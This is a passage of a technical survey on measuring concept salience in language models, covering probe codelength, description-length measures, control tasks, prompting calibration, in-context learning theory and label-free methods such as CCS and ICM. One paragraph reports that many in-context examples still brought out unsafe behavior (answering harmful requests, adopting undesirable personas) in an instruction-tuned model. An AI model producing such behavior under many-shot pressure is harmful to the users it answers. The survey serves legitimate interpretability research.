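In the ELMo experiment, codelength corrected the misleading result from accuracy. At the lowest layer, encoding the real parts of speech took 173,000 bits and encoding the random tags took 302,000, although the probe was more accurate on the random tags. One layer up, they took 96,000 and 515,000 bits. Voita and Titov also computed a second kind of codelength, which directly includes the complexity of the probe's weights. It followed the same pattern, which suggests that needing few labels and needing only a simple probe are closely related.

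Codelength still does not detect small differences between models well. In *The Rediscovery Hypothesis* (2021), versions of an older model called CoVe had indistinguishable codelengths for one grammatical property, even though their prediction losses ranged from 1.9 to 2.5. But across the full range of models, better ones tended to have shorter codelengths.

### Sample complexity and surplus description length

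Codelength depends on how many labels are sent. If the invented dataset had another 128 labels, at 0.3 bits each, A's total would rise to 87.2 bits and B's to 104.8. The difference would still be 17.6 bits, but B's code would be 20% longer than A's, down from 36%.

Whitney and colleagues avoid this by fixing a target loss ε and measuring what it takes to reach it. Let L(n) be the expected loss of a probe trained on n labels. The sample complexity is the smallest number of labels that meets the target:

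smallest n such that L(n) ≤ ε

In the example, with a target of 0.4 bits, concept A needs 16 labels and concept B needs 64. With a target of 0.3 bits, both need 64. Comparing label counts at a single target can hide a large difference between two curves, which is one more reason to publish the curves.

Surplus description length adds up the loss above the target as labels arrive:

SDL = Σ max(0, L(i) − ε), summed over i = 1, 2, 3, …

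With a target of 0.3 bits, concept A has a surplus of 10.4 bits and concept B has a surplus of 28 bits. More labels wouldn't change either number, since both probes have already reached the target. If a probe hasn't reached the target when the labels run out, both measures give only a lower bound.

Whitney and colleagues also found that, in practice, the ranking of representations changes with the number of labels. They compared three representations of handwritten digits. With 60 labels, features from a network that compresses and reconstructs the digits gave the lowest loss. With 31,936 labels, those features gave the highest loss, and features from a network trained on photographs gave the lowest. To reach a loss of 0.1, the photograph network's features needed 3,395 labels and the raw pixels needed 31,936. The compression network's features never reached that target. For parts of speech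 in ELMo, codelength was shortest for the lowest layer with 461 labels and for the middle layer with 474,838.

Their measures compare several representations on one task. Their suggested target is the loss of a large model trained on all the raw data. Choosing a target is harder in research on salience, which compares several concepts in one model, but a similar approach works. As with the count of weak labels, each concept can have a target based on its own ceiling. This also removes part of the effect of bad reference labels. If 10% of a concept's labels are randomly wrong, even a perfect probe has a loss of about 0.47 bits per label. Over 128 labels that comes to about 60 bits, more than the entire codelength for concept A. Raw codelength would therefore make the noisier concept look less salient, however clearly the model represented it.

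### Choices that can change the ranking

A linear probe can only read concepts that lie along a single direction. A probe with hidden layers can combine activations in more complicated ways, so it may reach high accuracy on a concept that a linear probe misses, but it usually needs more labels. Changing the probe can therefore change which of two concepts ranks as more salient. Voita and Titov tried ten probe designs with one or two hidden layers. In eight of them, accuracy at the lowest layer was higher for random tags than for real parts of speech, while codelength ranked the two correctly in all ten. But real parts of speech are easy to tell apart from random tags, and Voita and Titov had nearly a million labels. The ranking of two real concepts with similar curves might well change between designs.

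Regularization matters more when labels are scarce. A linear probe on d activations can fit any labelling of up to d + 1 examples, as long as their activation vectors are affinely independent. With 4,096 activations and 128 labels, it can therefore fit the training labels perfectly, even random ones. Its predictions on new texts then depend on which of the many perfect fits training produces. The usual remedy is to penalize large weights by adding λ(w · w) to the loss, where λ sets the strength of the penalty.

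This penalty makes the scale of the activations important. If two classes lie a distance g apart along some direction, the probe needs a weight proportional to 1/g to separate them, and the penalty grows with 1/g². A concept with a gap of 10 incurs a hundredth of the penalty of one with a gap of 1. Many experimenters standardize the activations first, subtracting each one's mean and dividing by its standard deviation, which can remove much of the advantage of a large gap. It isn't obvious that they should, because the model's later layers read the unstandardized activations, so a concept that produces large differences may be easier for the model to use. It is best to report the ranking with and without standardizing.

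Concepts also become easiest to detect at different layers. A probe can detect whether a text contains the word "sun" from the first layer, but detecting whether the text is true requires some processing by the model first. Goldberg and colleagues found, on images, that concepts became easier to separate with depth until the middle layers, then leveled off. Comparing all concepts at one layer therefore favors those that are easiest to detect there. It is fairer to search the same layers for each concept and pick the best layer using separate data.

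The labels for an imbalanced concept take few bits to encode even if the model doesn't represent the concept. When 80% of the labels are "no", a probe that ignores the activations and always gives "no" a probability of 80% needs an average of 0.72 bits per label, or about 92 bits for 128 labels. For a balanced concept, a probe that ignores the activations needs 128 bits. But a rare class also slows learning. If 1 in 100 requests is harmful, a random sample of 100 will contain one harmful example on average, and often none. Balancing the classes solves both problems. If that isn't possible, the experimenter should report how many fewer bits the probe needs than one that always predicts the class frequencies.

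### Control tasks

The random tags in the ELMo experiment are a control task. Hewitt and Liang (2019) introduced control tasks in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* to test whether a probe has read the concept from the model or has learned the task by itself. A probe could learn that "walk" is a verb by memorizing the word, without using anything the model computed about the sentence. Random tags measure how much it can memorize. They have no linguistic meaning, but a given word always has the same tag, so a probe that has memorized each word's tag will also do well on new sentences. Selectivity is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

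Hewitt and Liang found that popular probes on ELMo weren't selective. Dropout, which switches off random parts of the probe during training, didn't make probes with hidden layers more selective, though other forms of regularization did. Probes on ELMo's first layer above the word embeddings identified parts of speech slightly more accurately than probes on the second layer, but were much less selective.

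That result shows how much depends on the measure. In Voita and Titov's version of the experiment, the second of these layers looks better by selectivity (7.9 points, against 5.6 for the first), but the first looks better by codelength for real parts of speech (96,000 bits, against 115,000 for the second). Selectivity rises at the second layer because the random tags become harder to learn there, not because grammar becomes easier to read. The tags are probably harder to learn because the identity of each word is less prominent.

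*Probing via Prompting* (2022) makes a similar criticism. It found that control accuracy dropped substantially when a random model replaced the trained one, so control accuracy depends on the model's activations as well as the probe. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects to the goal itself, arguing that memorization is part of knowing a language and that penalizing probes for it leads researchers to choose probes that are too simple. This objection matters less for salience, where the question is how few labels a probe needs to learn a concept and the control task only provides a baseline.

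Control tasks for whole statements need a slightly different design. An experimenter could randomly assign each country a "yes" or "no" and label every statement by the country it mentions. If a probe needs 40 labeled statements to learn truth and 45 to learn these random labels (invented numbers), truth is hardly more accessible than an arbitrary way of dividing up the statements. Because the labels are random, this control differs from the control concept described earlier, which is a real property of the texts.

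Probes can read off arbitrary combinations of features, as the country labels also illustrate. To reach 96.3% accuracy on random tags, a probe had to combine thousands of word identities into meaningless classes. Even a linear probe can do this on a smaller scale. If a model has separate directions for "mentions France" and "is in the past tense", adding them gives a direction that separates texts with either property from texts with neither. A probe for "French or past tense" might be very accurate, even though nobody would call that a concept of the model. A few such combinations, built from features that the model represents well, make a demanding baseline. If a concept takes as many labels as they do, the probe may have assembled it from other features.

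### Readable and used

The main objection to probing is that a probe can find information in the activations that the model doesn't use. Text carries a lot of information that has no bearing on the next word, and some of it remains in the activations. A probe might learn to detect falsehood from 20 labels even if the truth of an answer has little effect on whether the model gives it.

Some applications of probes don't depend on whether the model uses the concept. A developer monitoring a model, for example, only needs the activations to separate the classes. Fine-tuning on weak labels may also cause a readable concept to influence the output when it previously did not. If Lovering and colleagues are right that ease of extraction helps predict which feature a fine-tuned model follows, the number of labels a probe needs is better evidence of use than its final accuracy.

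A more direct reply is to remove the part of the activations that the probe reads and check whether the model's answers change. Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024) did something similar in *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, using small models they had fine-tuned to recognize names of people, places and organizations. They ranked neurons by how differently each responded to place names, then set the weights of the top half to zero. In DistilBERT, the F1 score for recognizing names fell from 0.937 to 0.034.

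Removing half of a network could break it whatever the removed neurons did, so the drop doesn't prove that the model used those neurons. Lo and colleagues also removed random neurons from another model, DistilGPT2, and F1 fell from 0.443 to 0.219, a larger drop than when they removed the neurons associated with place names. In that model, then, the neurons that responded most distinctively to the concept weren't the ones the task depended on most.

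Even a clean intervention can be hard to interpret. When Lo and colleagues retrained the damaged DistilBERT, it recovered to 0.915 within two passes through the data, and neurons in earlier layers took over representing the concept. If a model's answers don't change after an intervention, the model may never have used the concept, or it may have another copy elsewhere. If they do change, the intervention may have damaged other features along the same direction. Intervening on the control directions too helps with this last problem, because doing so should cause as much general damage.

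### How few parameters recover a capability

Another way around the objection is to train the model itself and score its own answers. To keep the training from teaching the concept, the experimenter can limit how much of the model is allowed to change. Donoway and colleagues did this in *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*. They trained a small number of randomly chosen parameters and measured how much of the gap between the pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one this recovered. (This isn't the gap in PGR, which starts from the weak supervisor.)

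Between 10 and 100 parameters could recover up to 50% of the gap, and thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95%. Across tasks, model sizes and model families, the relationship between the number of parameters and the share of the gap recovered followed a logistic curve, which rises slowly, then quickly, then slowly again. These counts are upper bounds, because a better choice of parameters might recover as much with fewer.

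A rough calculation suggests that training so few parameters is unlikely to have taught the models anything substantial. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) measured how much information fine-tuning can store and found 3.95 bits per parameter when all parameters were trainable. At that rate, 100 parameters hold about 400 bits, or roughly fifty characters of uncompressed text, so most of what the models needed must already have been there. Part of the improvement may also have come from correcting the form of the answers. A base model that has the information to answer correctly can still score badly by answering in the wrong form, and a few parameters may be enough to fix that.

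Counting trainable parameters could measure salience much as counting labels does. If two concepts have similar ceilings, the one that reaches 95% with fewer trainable parameters is easier to elicit. The number needed also depends on the task in the expected direction. *Predicting When Random Low-Dimensional Reparameterizations Train Neural Networks* (2026) reports that an image model needed more trainable dimensions to sort pictures into 100 categories than into 10, with almost the same total number of parameters. The paper also tested a tiny pretrained language model on sentiment and found a sharp transition from failure to success as the number of dimensions grew. It used only one such model and one task, and warns against generalizing to large language models.

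### Eliciting and teaching

A low parameter count doesn't say how much a model learned from its labels. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose to measure that in bits. They fine-tune the model one batch at a time and add up how surprising each label was just before the model trained on it, which gives an online codelength for the model itself. They then subtract what the same number of labels would cost with the finished model:

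EDL = codelength − n × L_test

where n is the number of training labels and L_test is the finished model's loss on new examples. Excess description length (EDL) is closely related to surplus description length, but subtracts the loss the model actually reached instead of a target.

If the probes in the earlier example finish with a test loss of 0.3 bits, concepts A and B have EDLs of 10.4 and 28 bits. For a concept C that the probe never learns, each label takes 1 bit to encode, so the codelength is 128 bits, the same as for guessing, but the EDL is 0. A low EDL can therefore mean that the model needed to learn very little or that it failed to learn anything. It indicates a latent concept only if performance also improved a lot.

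Donoway and colleagues use this combination to tell whether training elicits a capability the model already has or teaches it a new one. If training elicits a capability, EDL is small compared with the improvement, and EDL per example falls steadily as the dataset grows. If training teaches a new one, EDL is large, and EDL per example may rise at first. They explain the rise using the example of a skill made of many separate pieces. If there are 100 pieces and each example shows one at random, seeing them all takes about 519 examples on average. Until then, each further example makes the earlier ones more useful.

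The researchers preview experiments on arithmetic and reasoning tasks with Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and a model trained on simple stories, and the two patterns appeared across the models. When they first taught a model multiplication through a different notation, a task that had looked like teaching began to look like elicitation, and the information needed fell by a factor of 10 to 100. This is the strongest evidence, because the measure changed when they changed what the model knew. Shuffling the labels brought EDL close to zero.

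Donoway and colleagues also compared full fine-tuning with small trainable adapters. Adapters fell behind once they had to absorb more than about 0.01 to 0.1 bits per parameter when eliciting, or more than about 1 bit per parameter when teaching. An adapter with 10,000 trainable parameters would therefore fall behind after 100 to 1,000 bits when eliciting and 10,000 or more when teaching. The elicitation limit is far below the roughly 4 bits that a parameter can store, so a lack of storage is unlikely to be the cause. Donoway and colleagues leave the explanation open.

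*Bits That Count* tests EDL on a wider range of tasks, including reading comprehension, science questions and instruction following. It reports that a single example with a few bits of information can sometimes unlock a large share of a model's best performance. Donoway and colleagues' explanation is that the example shows the model which of its existing abilities to use. A yes-or-no label provides at most one bit on average, so their claim that a label with little entropy can share many bits with the underlying rule can't be true on average. A single label can provide more than one bit, but only if it is an unlikely one. Suppose 1,024 rules are equally likely and only one of them predicts "yes" for a certain input. A "yes" label would identify the rule and provide 10 bits, but the label would nearly always be "no", which rules out only one rule. Examples with long written answers can provide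 far more information on average, so unlocking an ability with one example is more plausible for them.

The answer format can also distort these measurements. A model that has to learn to write "The answer is X" learns several easy bits of information early in training, which can make teaching look like elicitation. Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the answer. EDL also depends on the training procedure, including the learning rate, so comparisons between concepts should use the same procedure.

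Using EDL with weak labels would require more care, because the theory assumes that training and test labels come from the same source. If the weak supervisor provides both, a student that copies the supervisor's mistakes lowers its own test loss, and EDL includes those mistakes as useful information. If the test labels are correct, copying the mistakes raises the test loss, and EDL can become negative.

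## Measuring zero-shot and few-shot prompting accuracy

Prompting elicits a concept without training anything. It takes little compute and resembles how people usually use language models. But a base model only continues text, and it can continue a prompt badly for reasons unrelated to the concept.

### Turning an item into a score

For a concept with two classes, such as truth, a suitable procedure is:

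1. Write each item so that one of two words naturally comes next. Wen and colleagues' ending, "I think this Claim is", does this for "True" and "False". Each answer should be a single token.
2. Compute the difference in log-probability between the two answers, s(x) = log p("True" | x) − log p("False" | x).
3. Correct the score for the model's general bias toward one answer.
4. Repeat this with several wordings and average the results.
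5. Put 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and more labelled examples before the item, and plot accuracy against their number.

Reading the model's probabilities for the possible answers is safer than grading the answer it writes, which risks counting formatting errors as missing knowledge. In *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?* (2026), the prompt asks for only the name of a news article's category, but Llama 3.3 70B had trouble keeping to that format as examples made the prompt longer.

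The correction in step 3 can change many answers. In an invented example, a base model gives "True" 60% and "False" 10% after a false statement. The score is log 6, or about 1.8, so the uncorrected answer is "True". When a neutral filler such as "N/A" replaces the statement, the model gives the two answers 72% and 8%, a score of log 9, or about 2.2. Subtracting this from the first score gives −0.4, which changes the answer to "False". The choice of filler is arbitrary, so several are worth trying. One can instead subtract the median score over the dataset, which needs no labels but assumes balanced classes.

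Subtracting a constant from every score doesn't change the area under the ROC curve, because the items stay in the same order. An accuracy near 50% with an area of 0.85 therefore suggests that the model is biased toward one answer, not that it lacks the concept.

Labelled examples introduce their own biases. Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023) note in *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* that models tend to favour the most common label in the prompt and the most recent one. To counter these biases, they balanced the labels, shuffled the examples and calibrated the answers.

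*PromptSource* (2022) describes a public collection of prompts that experimenters can use to vary the wording. In January 2022 it held 2,052 English prompts for 170 datasets, an average of 7.6 per dataset or subset. Selecting the best wording requires labelled items, which should be included in the label count, just as validation labels are for a probe. Reporting the mean and spread of accuracy over all wordings is fairer than reporting only the best result.

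### Reading the curve

Zero-shot accuracy depends on salience and on whether the prompt names the concept in a form that the model follows. Si and colleagues gave the base version of GPT-3 prompts with 16 examples that fitted two features equally well, then tried to steer it toward one of them. An explicit instruction naming the dataset's standard concept moved the answers only 1.6 points toward it, and an instruction naming the rival feature moved them 2.4 points the wrong way. Meaningful label words, such as "positive" and "negative" in place of 1 and 0, moved the answers 11.9 and 15.6 points in the right direction. In a version of GPT-3 with instruction tuning, which is fine-tuning on requests and good responses, the same instructions moved the answers 12.2 and 24.2 points in the right direction. A base model may therefore score badly after a clear instruction because it isn't treating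 the text as an instruction.

The slope should reflect how quickly examples single out the concept, but examples also show the model what the texts look like, which answers are possible and how the prompt is laid out. To separate these effects, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, kept the examples and replaced their labels with random ones. They used six language models, including base GPT-3, and 26 datasets in total, usually with 16 examples per prompt.

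Random labels lowered performance by only 2.6 points on average in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice, and in most cases performance stayed well above the zero-shot level. For GPT-J, a base model with 6 billion parameters, even labels that were always wrong preserved 97% of the improvement in multiple choice, though they cut performance by nearly 10% in classification. The rest of the prompt mattered more. Replacing the example texts with sentences from an unrelated source usually lowered performance by 3 to 16 points. Using random English words as labels lowered it by 5 to 16 points when the researchers scored the answers directly. Performance barely improved beyond eight examples.

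Most of the early rise in such a curve therefore comes from the format. The gap between the curves for correct and random labels measures how much the model learns from the labels. If the gap is small and both curves are high, the texts and the label words were enough to bring out the concept, which suggests that it is salient. If the gap is small because both curves are near chance, the model got little from the examples with either kind of label.

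The control also needs meaningful label words. With arbitrary labels such as "A" and "B", the model can learn which letter means "true" only from the pairing of texts and labels, so random pairing should give chance accuracy on average, even for the most salient concept. It makes sense to run the experiment with both kinds of label, using meaningful words to test whether naming the concept is enough and arbitrary ones to measure how many examples the model needs when the prompt doesn't name it. Si and colleagues cite later work in which larger models learned from flipped or meaningless labels, so the small effect of random labels may not hold for current models.

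### How many labels a prompt is worth

Zero-shot accuracy and label counts are in different units, but Le Scao and Rush (2021), in *How Many Data Points is a Prompt Worth?*, found a way to convert one into the other. They fine-tuned RoBERTa, a model that fills in missing words, in two ways. In one version, they added a generic classifier. In the other, they wrote the task as a question with a blank, such as "Based on the previous passage, can u marry a dead person in france?", and trained the model to fill the blank with "Yes" or "No". They drew a learning curve for each version, starting from 10 labels.

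At any accuracy y that both versions reach, the horizontal distance between the curves is the number of labels that the prompt saves. Averaging it over the range of shared accuracies gives

advantage = 1 / (y_max − y_min) × ∫ [n_classifier(y) − n_prompt(y)] dy

On MNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, the prompt was worth about 3,500 labels. It was worth about 750 on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about a passage, and about 280 on RTE, a smaller dataset of the same kind as MNLI. On WiC, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, it was worth −424 labels, meaning the generic classifier learned faster.

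"How Many Data Points Is a Prompt Worth?" includes a control that replaces the answer words with random first names. On MNLI, the prompt with random names was still worth about 3,400 labeled examples compared with the classifier, so the meaning of "yes" and "no" contributed almost nothing there. On BoolQ the advantage fell to about 450 examples, and on RTE it disappeared. Part of a prompt's worth evidently comes from turning the task into the kind of blank-filling used to pretrain RoBERTa.

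A similar conversion would work for a frozen base model. If a zero-shot prompt reaches 74% and a linear probe on the same model needs 120 labels to match it (invented numbers), the prompt replaces 120 labels. But a higher figure doesn't mean the concept is more salient. If a concept is so prominent that a probe learns it from 10 labels, even a perfect prompt can't replace more than 10. Dataset size also limits the figure. MNLI has 392,702 training examples, while the smallest dataset in the study had 250. The conversion is most useful to a developer who wants to know how much labelling a good description can replace.

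### In-context learning as inference

Learning from examples in a prompt, with no change to the model's weights, is called in-context learning. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, explain why next-token training might produce it. Their example is a prompt that states that Albert Einstein was German and Mahatma Gandhi was Indian, then breaks off after "Marie Curie was". GPT-3's most likely continuation is "Polish". In pretraining, the model had to work out what kind of document it was reading in order to predict the next word. Someone who recognises a short biography can expect a nationality soon after the name. In the prompt, the same inference picks out what the examples have in common:

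p(answer | prompt) = Σ p(answer | concept, prompt) × p(concept | prompt), summed over concepts

p(concept | prompt) ∝ p(concept) × p(prompt | concept)

The factor p(concept) is the prior, as in the toy model of weak labels. Xie and colleagues prove that, with enough examples, the model infers the right concept whatever its prior, as long as the prior isn't zero. The proof requires each example to favor the right concept over every other one by more than the error introduced by the prompt's odd format. The format is odd because ordinary text rarely jumps from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi". They also show that longer examples reduce the error, so the texts provide information as well as the labels do. This would help explain why random labels did so little harm. The proofs assume a model that perfectly fits a simplified kind of pretraining text, generated by a mixture of hidden Markov models.

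If the theory is roughly right, a curve of performance against the number of examples should reveal the prior. Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, derive a formula for that curve. In its practical form, the probability of a correct next example after n examples is

p(n) = (ρ⁺ P⁺^(Kn+1) + ρ⁻ P⁻^(Kn+1)) / (ρ⁺ P⁺^(Kn) + ρ⁻ P⁻^(Kn))

Here ρ⁺ is the prior for the intended task and ρ⁻ the prior for the alternatives. P⁺ and P⁻ are the probabilities of a correct example under each, and K measures how much the model learns per example. In an invented case where P⁺ is 0.9, P⁻ is 0.5 and K is 1, the intended task becomes the more likely one after about 8 examples if its prior is 1%, and after about 4 if its prior is 10%. The prior that best fits the observed curve is an estimate of salience.

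The Bayesian formula fits reasonably well, but so do three formulas without a Bayesian interpretation. Across seven instruction-tuned models with 1 to 405 billion parameters, the Bayesian formula's average error was about 16% of the mean probability, ranging from 7% for Llama 3.1 8B to 29% for Gemma 2B. The other three had average errors between 16.0% and 16.8%. The Bayesian formula extrapolated better in small models trained on synthetic data. Fitted to the first 5% of each curve, it predicted the rest with an error of 4.9%, compared with 6.2% to 11.4% for the others. Arora and colleagues don't claim to have shown that language models are Bayesian, because the alternatives fit equally well.

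A good fit to the curve doesn't guarantee that the prior is right. The synthetic data can test this, because all five sources were equally common in training. The fitted priors were roughly equal but noisy, and closer to equal when the examples were longer. With short examples, some of the difference between two fitted priors may therefore be an artefact. The formula also uses a single K for all tasks, so if one concept's examples are more informative than another's, the difference has to show up in the other parameters.

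The comparison most relevant to salience is between the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B. Instruction tuning lowered the fitted prior for unsafe behavior, which included answering harmful requests and adopting undesirable personalities. With enough examples in the prompt, unsafe behavior still came to dominate in both versions, so instruction tuning had made it less salient without removing it.

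Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, test the idea of a prior more directly, by changing it. They prompted Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with up to 128 examples of a persona, such as a narcissist or a moral nihilist, agreeing or disagreeing with statements. The persona's answer was "Yes" for half of the statements and "No" for the rest, so a general bias toward "Yes" couldn't pass for the persona. They model the log odds that the model answers as the persona would after N examples as

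log odds = b + γN^(1−α)

where b is the log of the prior odds, γ is the strength of the evidence, and α describes how quickly further examples lose their force. The persona becomes the more likely source of the answer at

N* = (−b / γ)^(1 / (1 − α))

Again using invented numbers, with γ at 1.5 and α at 0.5, a b of −6 requires 16 examples and a b of −3 requires 4. In the toy model, where every label counts fully, halving the gap in log odds would halve the number of labels. If later examples count for less, the number of examples exaggerates differences in salience, so b is a better basis for comparing concepts.

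The researchers then added a direction associated with the persona to the model's activations. Within a limited range of strengths, this shifted the log odds in proportion to the strength added and moved the whole curve left or right. On held-out data, predicted probabilities correlated with the model's actual probabilities at 0.98, and predicted crossover points correlated with observed ones at 0.97. The intervention acted as a change of prior should, which is better evidence than a good curve fit alone. But the held-out data came from other steering strengths with the same personas, so the result doesn't establish that b is comparable across unrelated concepts. Assistant training also suppresses some of these personas, so the same experiment on a base model would be more informative about salience.

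Both formulas describe averages. *In-Context Learning Dynamics with Random Binary Sequences* (2023) proposes that a model may switch suddenly from one concept to another, and that smooth average curves can hide these jumps. A gentle slope in the average might mean that every prompt improves gradually, or that each one jumps at a different point. Plotting the curves for individual prompts alongside the average would distinguish these cases.

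### Ambiguous examples

Ambiguous examples, like the true left-wing and false right-wing statements discussed earlier, test the prior more directly than fitting a curve does. The labels fit both features equally well, so which feature the model uses depends on its prior, apart from any influence of the texts themselves.

In one of Si and colleagues' tests, the prompt contained positive film reviews labelled 1 and negative restaurant reviews labelled 0, so the label could stand for either the sentiment or the source of the review. The test items, such as positive restaurant reviews, separated the two. Every prompt had 16 examples, and the researchers averaged results over three sets of examples and 1,200 test items. They also ran a version in which half of the examples fitted only the intended concept. The table gives results for base GPT-3.

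| Intended concept | Rival feature | Followed the intended concept, ambiguous examples | Same, after half the examples ruled out the rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Length of the review | 98.4% | not tested |
| Sentiment | Final punctuation | 98.3% | not tested |
| Sentiment | Source of the review | 56.1% | not tested |
| Toxicity | Religion mentioned | 51.4% | 50.7% |
| Toxicity | Length of the comment | 36.6% | 53.6% |
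| Toxicity | Words in capitals | 32.4% | 51.2% |
| Entailment | Genre of the text | 11.5% | 53.4% |
| Entailment | Shared words | 30.5% | 54.9% |
| Answer to the question | Opening verb of the question | 39.8% | 63.5% |

Sentiment clearly beat its competing features, averaging 89%, although the source of the review came close. Entailment (whether one sentence follows from another) averaged 32% and lost badly to genre. Correct answers to yes-or-no questions averaged 38%, and toxicity averaged 46%. In the instruction-tuned version, entailment and correct answers rose to 66% and 73%, while toxicity stayed at 46%. Instruction tuning can evidently change which feature wins, which is another reason to measure salience in base models.

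The last column makes the losses harder to interpret. The two features disagree on every test item, so guessing scores 50% on both. When half of the 16 examples ruled out the rival, the rival matched only 8 labels, no better than chance. A model that could recognize toxicity from these examples should then have followed it. GPT-3 did so on only 51% of items across all toxicity rivals, and the averages for entailment and correct answers were 53% and 54%. It had apparently stopped using the rival without picking up the intended concept. Its earlier preference for genre over entailment may therefore reflect its difficulty with entailment more than the relative salience of two concepts it could use equally well.

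The results for sentiment don't have this problem. When half of the examples supported final punctuation and contradicted sentiment, GPT-3 still followed sentiment on 73% of items. When half supported the source of the review instead, it followed the source on 99.7%. An experimenter could turn this into a scale by increasing the number of decisive examples until the model follows the rival feature on half of the items. A model with a stronger original preference would need more of these examples.

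These experiments used GPT-3 in January 2023, so the ranking may differ in newer base models. It is also unclear whether ambiguous prompts and probes give consistent results. Lovering and colleagues found that fine-tuned models tend to follow the feature that is easier to extract, but Si and colleagues caution that the idea of extractability doesn't transfer easily to in-context learning.

### How prompting goes wrong

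When a model is sensitive to wording, its accuracy varies widely between prompts. If truth scores between 62% and 81% across ten wordings and harmlessness between 66% and 79% (invented numbers), the experiment can't rank the two concepts. Writing prompts carefully doesn't reliably solve this, as Min and colleagues found that hand-written templates for each dataset didn't always beat minimal ones. In Le Scao and Rush's study, accuracy usually varied less between wordings than between training runs, but their models were fine-tuned, which can help a model adapt to an awkward question. The main exception was BoolQ with few labels, the condition closest to prompting a frozen model.

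If a model has memorized a benchmark, its zero-shot accuracy will be high and will barely change as examples are added to the prompt, just as it would for a very salient concept. Experimenters can check for memorization by changing a detail in each item so that the correct answer flips, since a model that relies on memory will tend to repeat the old answer. They can also test the model on items written after its training data were collected. Without these checks, benchmark items that leaked into the pretraining data may bias a comparison in favor of capability traits.

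Conversely, a model can score at chance on a concept it has. Bigelow and colleagues chose personas that the model was unlikely to adopt at first but could learn within 128 examples, an ability that a zero-shot test alone would have missed. The scoring method can also cause chance-level scores. Min and colleagues scored each model directly, by the probability of the label given the text, and in reverse, by the probability of the text given the label. With direct scoring, GPT-2, GPT-J and one other base model did no better than guessing on many classification datasets. They don't mention this problem for the reverse method. If accuracy rises steeply once correct examples are added, or if a probe needs very few labels, this suggests that the model has the concept and the prompt failed to elicit it.

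Accuracy can fall as examples are added. Xie and colleagues reproduced this in small models trained on synthetic text, where zero-shot prompts sometimes beat prompts with examples. Very long prompts can also lower accuracy. Arora and colleagues discarded the last 10% of each model's context window, the longest text it can process at once, because many models got worse near the end. In their comparison, the base version of Llama 3.1 8B also got worse. A base model's low score with the largest number of examples may therefore reflect the length of the prompt, and its highest score across all numbers of examples is a better estimate of what prompting can elicit.

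## Recovering a concept without labels

Labelling examples for a probe or a prompt indicates which concept is intended. Label-free methods instead take a model and a set of unlabelled texts, and return a way of sorting the texts into two classes. If the classes match the intended concept, that concept is salient enough in the model for the method to find it with no hint beyond the wording of the prompt.

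### Contrast pairs

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) introduced Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS) in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, a year before Burns led the weak-to-strong study. CCS relies on the fact that "yes" and "no" can't both be the right answer to a clear-cut question. It has five steps:

1. Turn each question into a contrast pair, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No".
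2. Run both texts through the model and save the activations at the last token.
3. Subtract the average of all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text, and do the same for the "No" texts. Otherwise the most obvious difference between the two texts in a pair would be their last word.
4. Train a linear probe that gives each text a probability of being true, using the loss below in place of labels.
5. Answer each question by averaging the probability of its "Yes" text and one minus the probability of its "No" text.

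If p⁺ and p⁻ are the probabilities for the "Yes" and "No" texts, the loss for one pair is

L = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, and the second is zero when one of them is 0. Suppose the probe gives the two cat texts 0.9 and 0.2 (invented numbers). The loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, and averaging 0.9 with 1 − 0.2 gives a probability of 0.85 that the answer is "yes". Giving both texts 0.5 would raise the loss to 0.25, all from the second term, and giving both 0 would raise it to 1, all from the first.

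The loss doesn't determine which side of the probe means "true", because a probe with the two sides swapped has about the same loss. Burns, Ye and colleagues tried both assignments and reported the higher accuracy. On their usual test set of 400 items, this raises the average score of random guessing from 50% to about 52%.

They also tested a method with no consistency requirement. It takes the difference between the two activation vectors in each pair, uses principal component analysis (PCA) to find the direction along which these differences vary most (the top principal component), and splits the pairs at zero along that direction.

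CCS was right 71.2% of the time and PCA 70.1%, averaged over ten datasets and five models. Zero-shot prompting, corrected for bias toward one answer, was right 67.2% of the time, and a probe trained on correct labels 83.7%. CCS worked fairly well with few unlabelled pairs, sometimes with only one, though results with one pair varied widely between datasets. Burns, Ye and colleagues conclude that truth is a salient feature, because it often lies along the direction of greatest variance and takes little data to find.

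This conclusion is weaker for base models, because several of the five models had extra training on labelled tasks. GPT-J, an ordinary base model, reached only 61.7% with CCS, against 78.1% with the supervised probe. Its gain over chance with CCS was 42% of its gain with the supervised probe, compared with 63% for the five-model average. "Truth" in these datasets also often means the correctness of a claim such as "the sentiment of this review is positive", so some of the apparent salience of truth may be the salience of sentiment. However, a CCS probe trained only on Amazon reviews averaged 71.8% across the datasets, which suggests that correct answers to different kinds of question have something in common in the activations.

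### How ICM searches for labels

Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), the method of Wen and colleagues, uses the model's predictions instead of its activations. It looks for a set of labels in which the model can predict each label from all the others. For a labelled dataset D, this mutual predictability is

P(D) = Σ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labelled examples)

where xᵢ is a text and yᵢ its label. The model reads the other examples as a few-shot prompt. A second quantity, I(D), counts contradictions, such as two different answers to the same sum both labelled "True". The overall score is

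U(D) = αP(D) − I(D)

where α sets the relative weight of the two parts and usually starts at 50.

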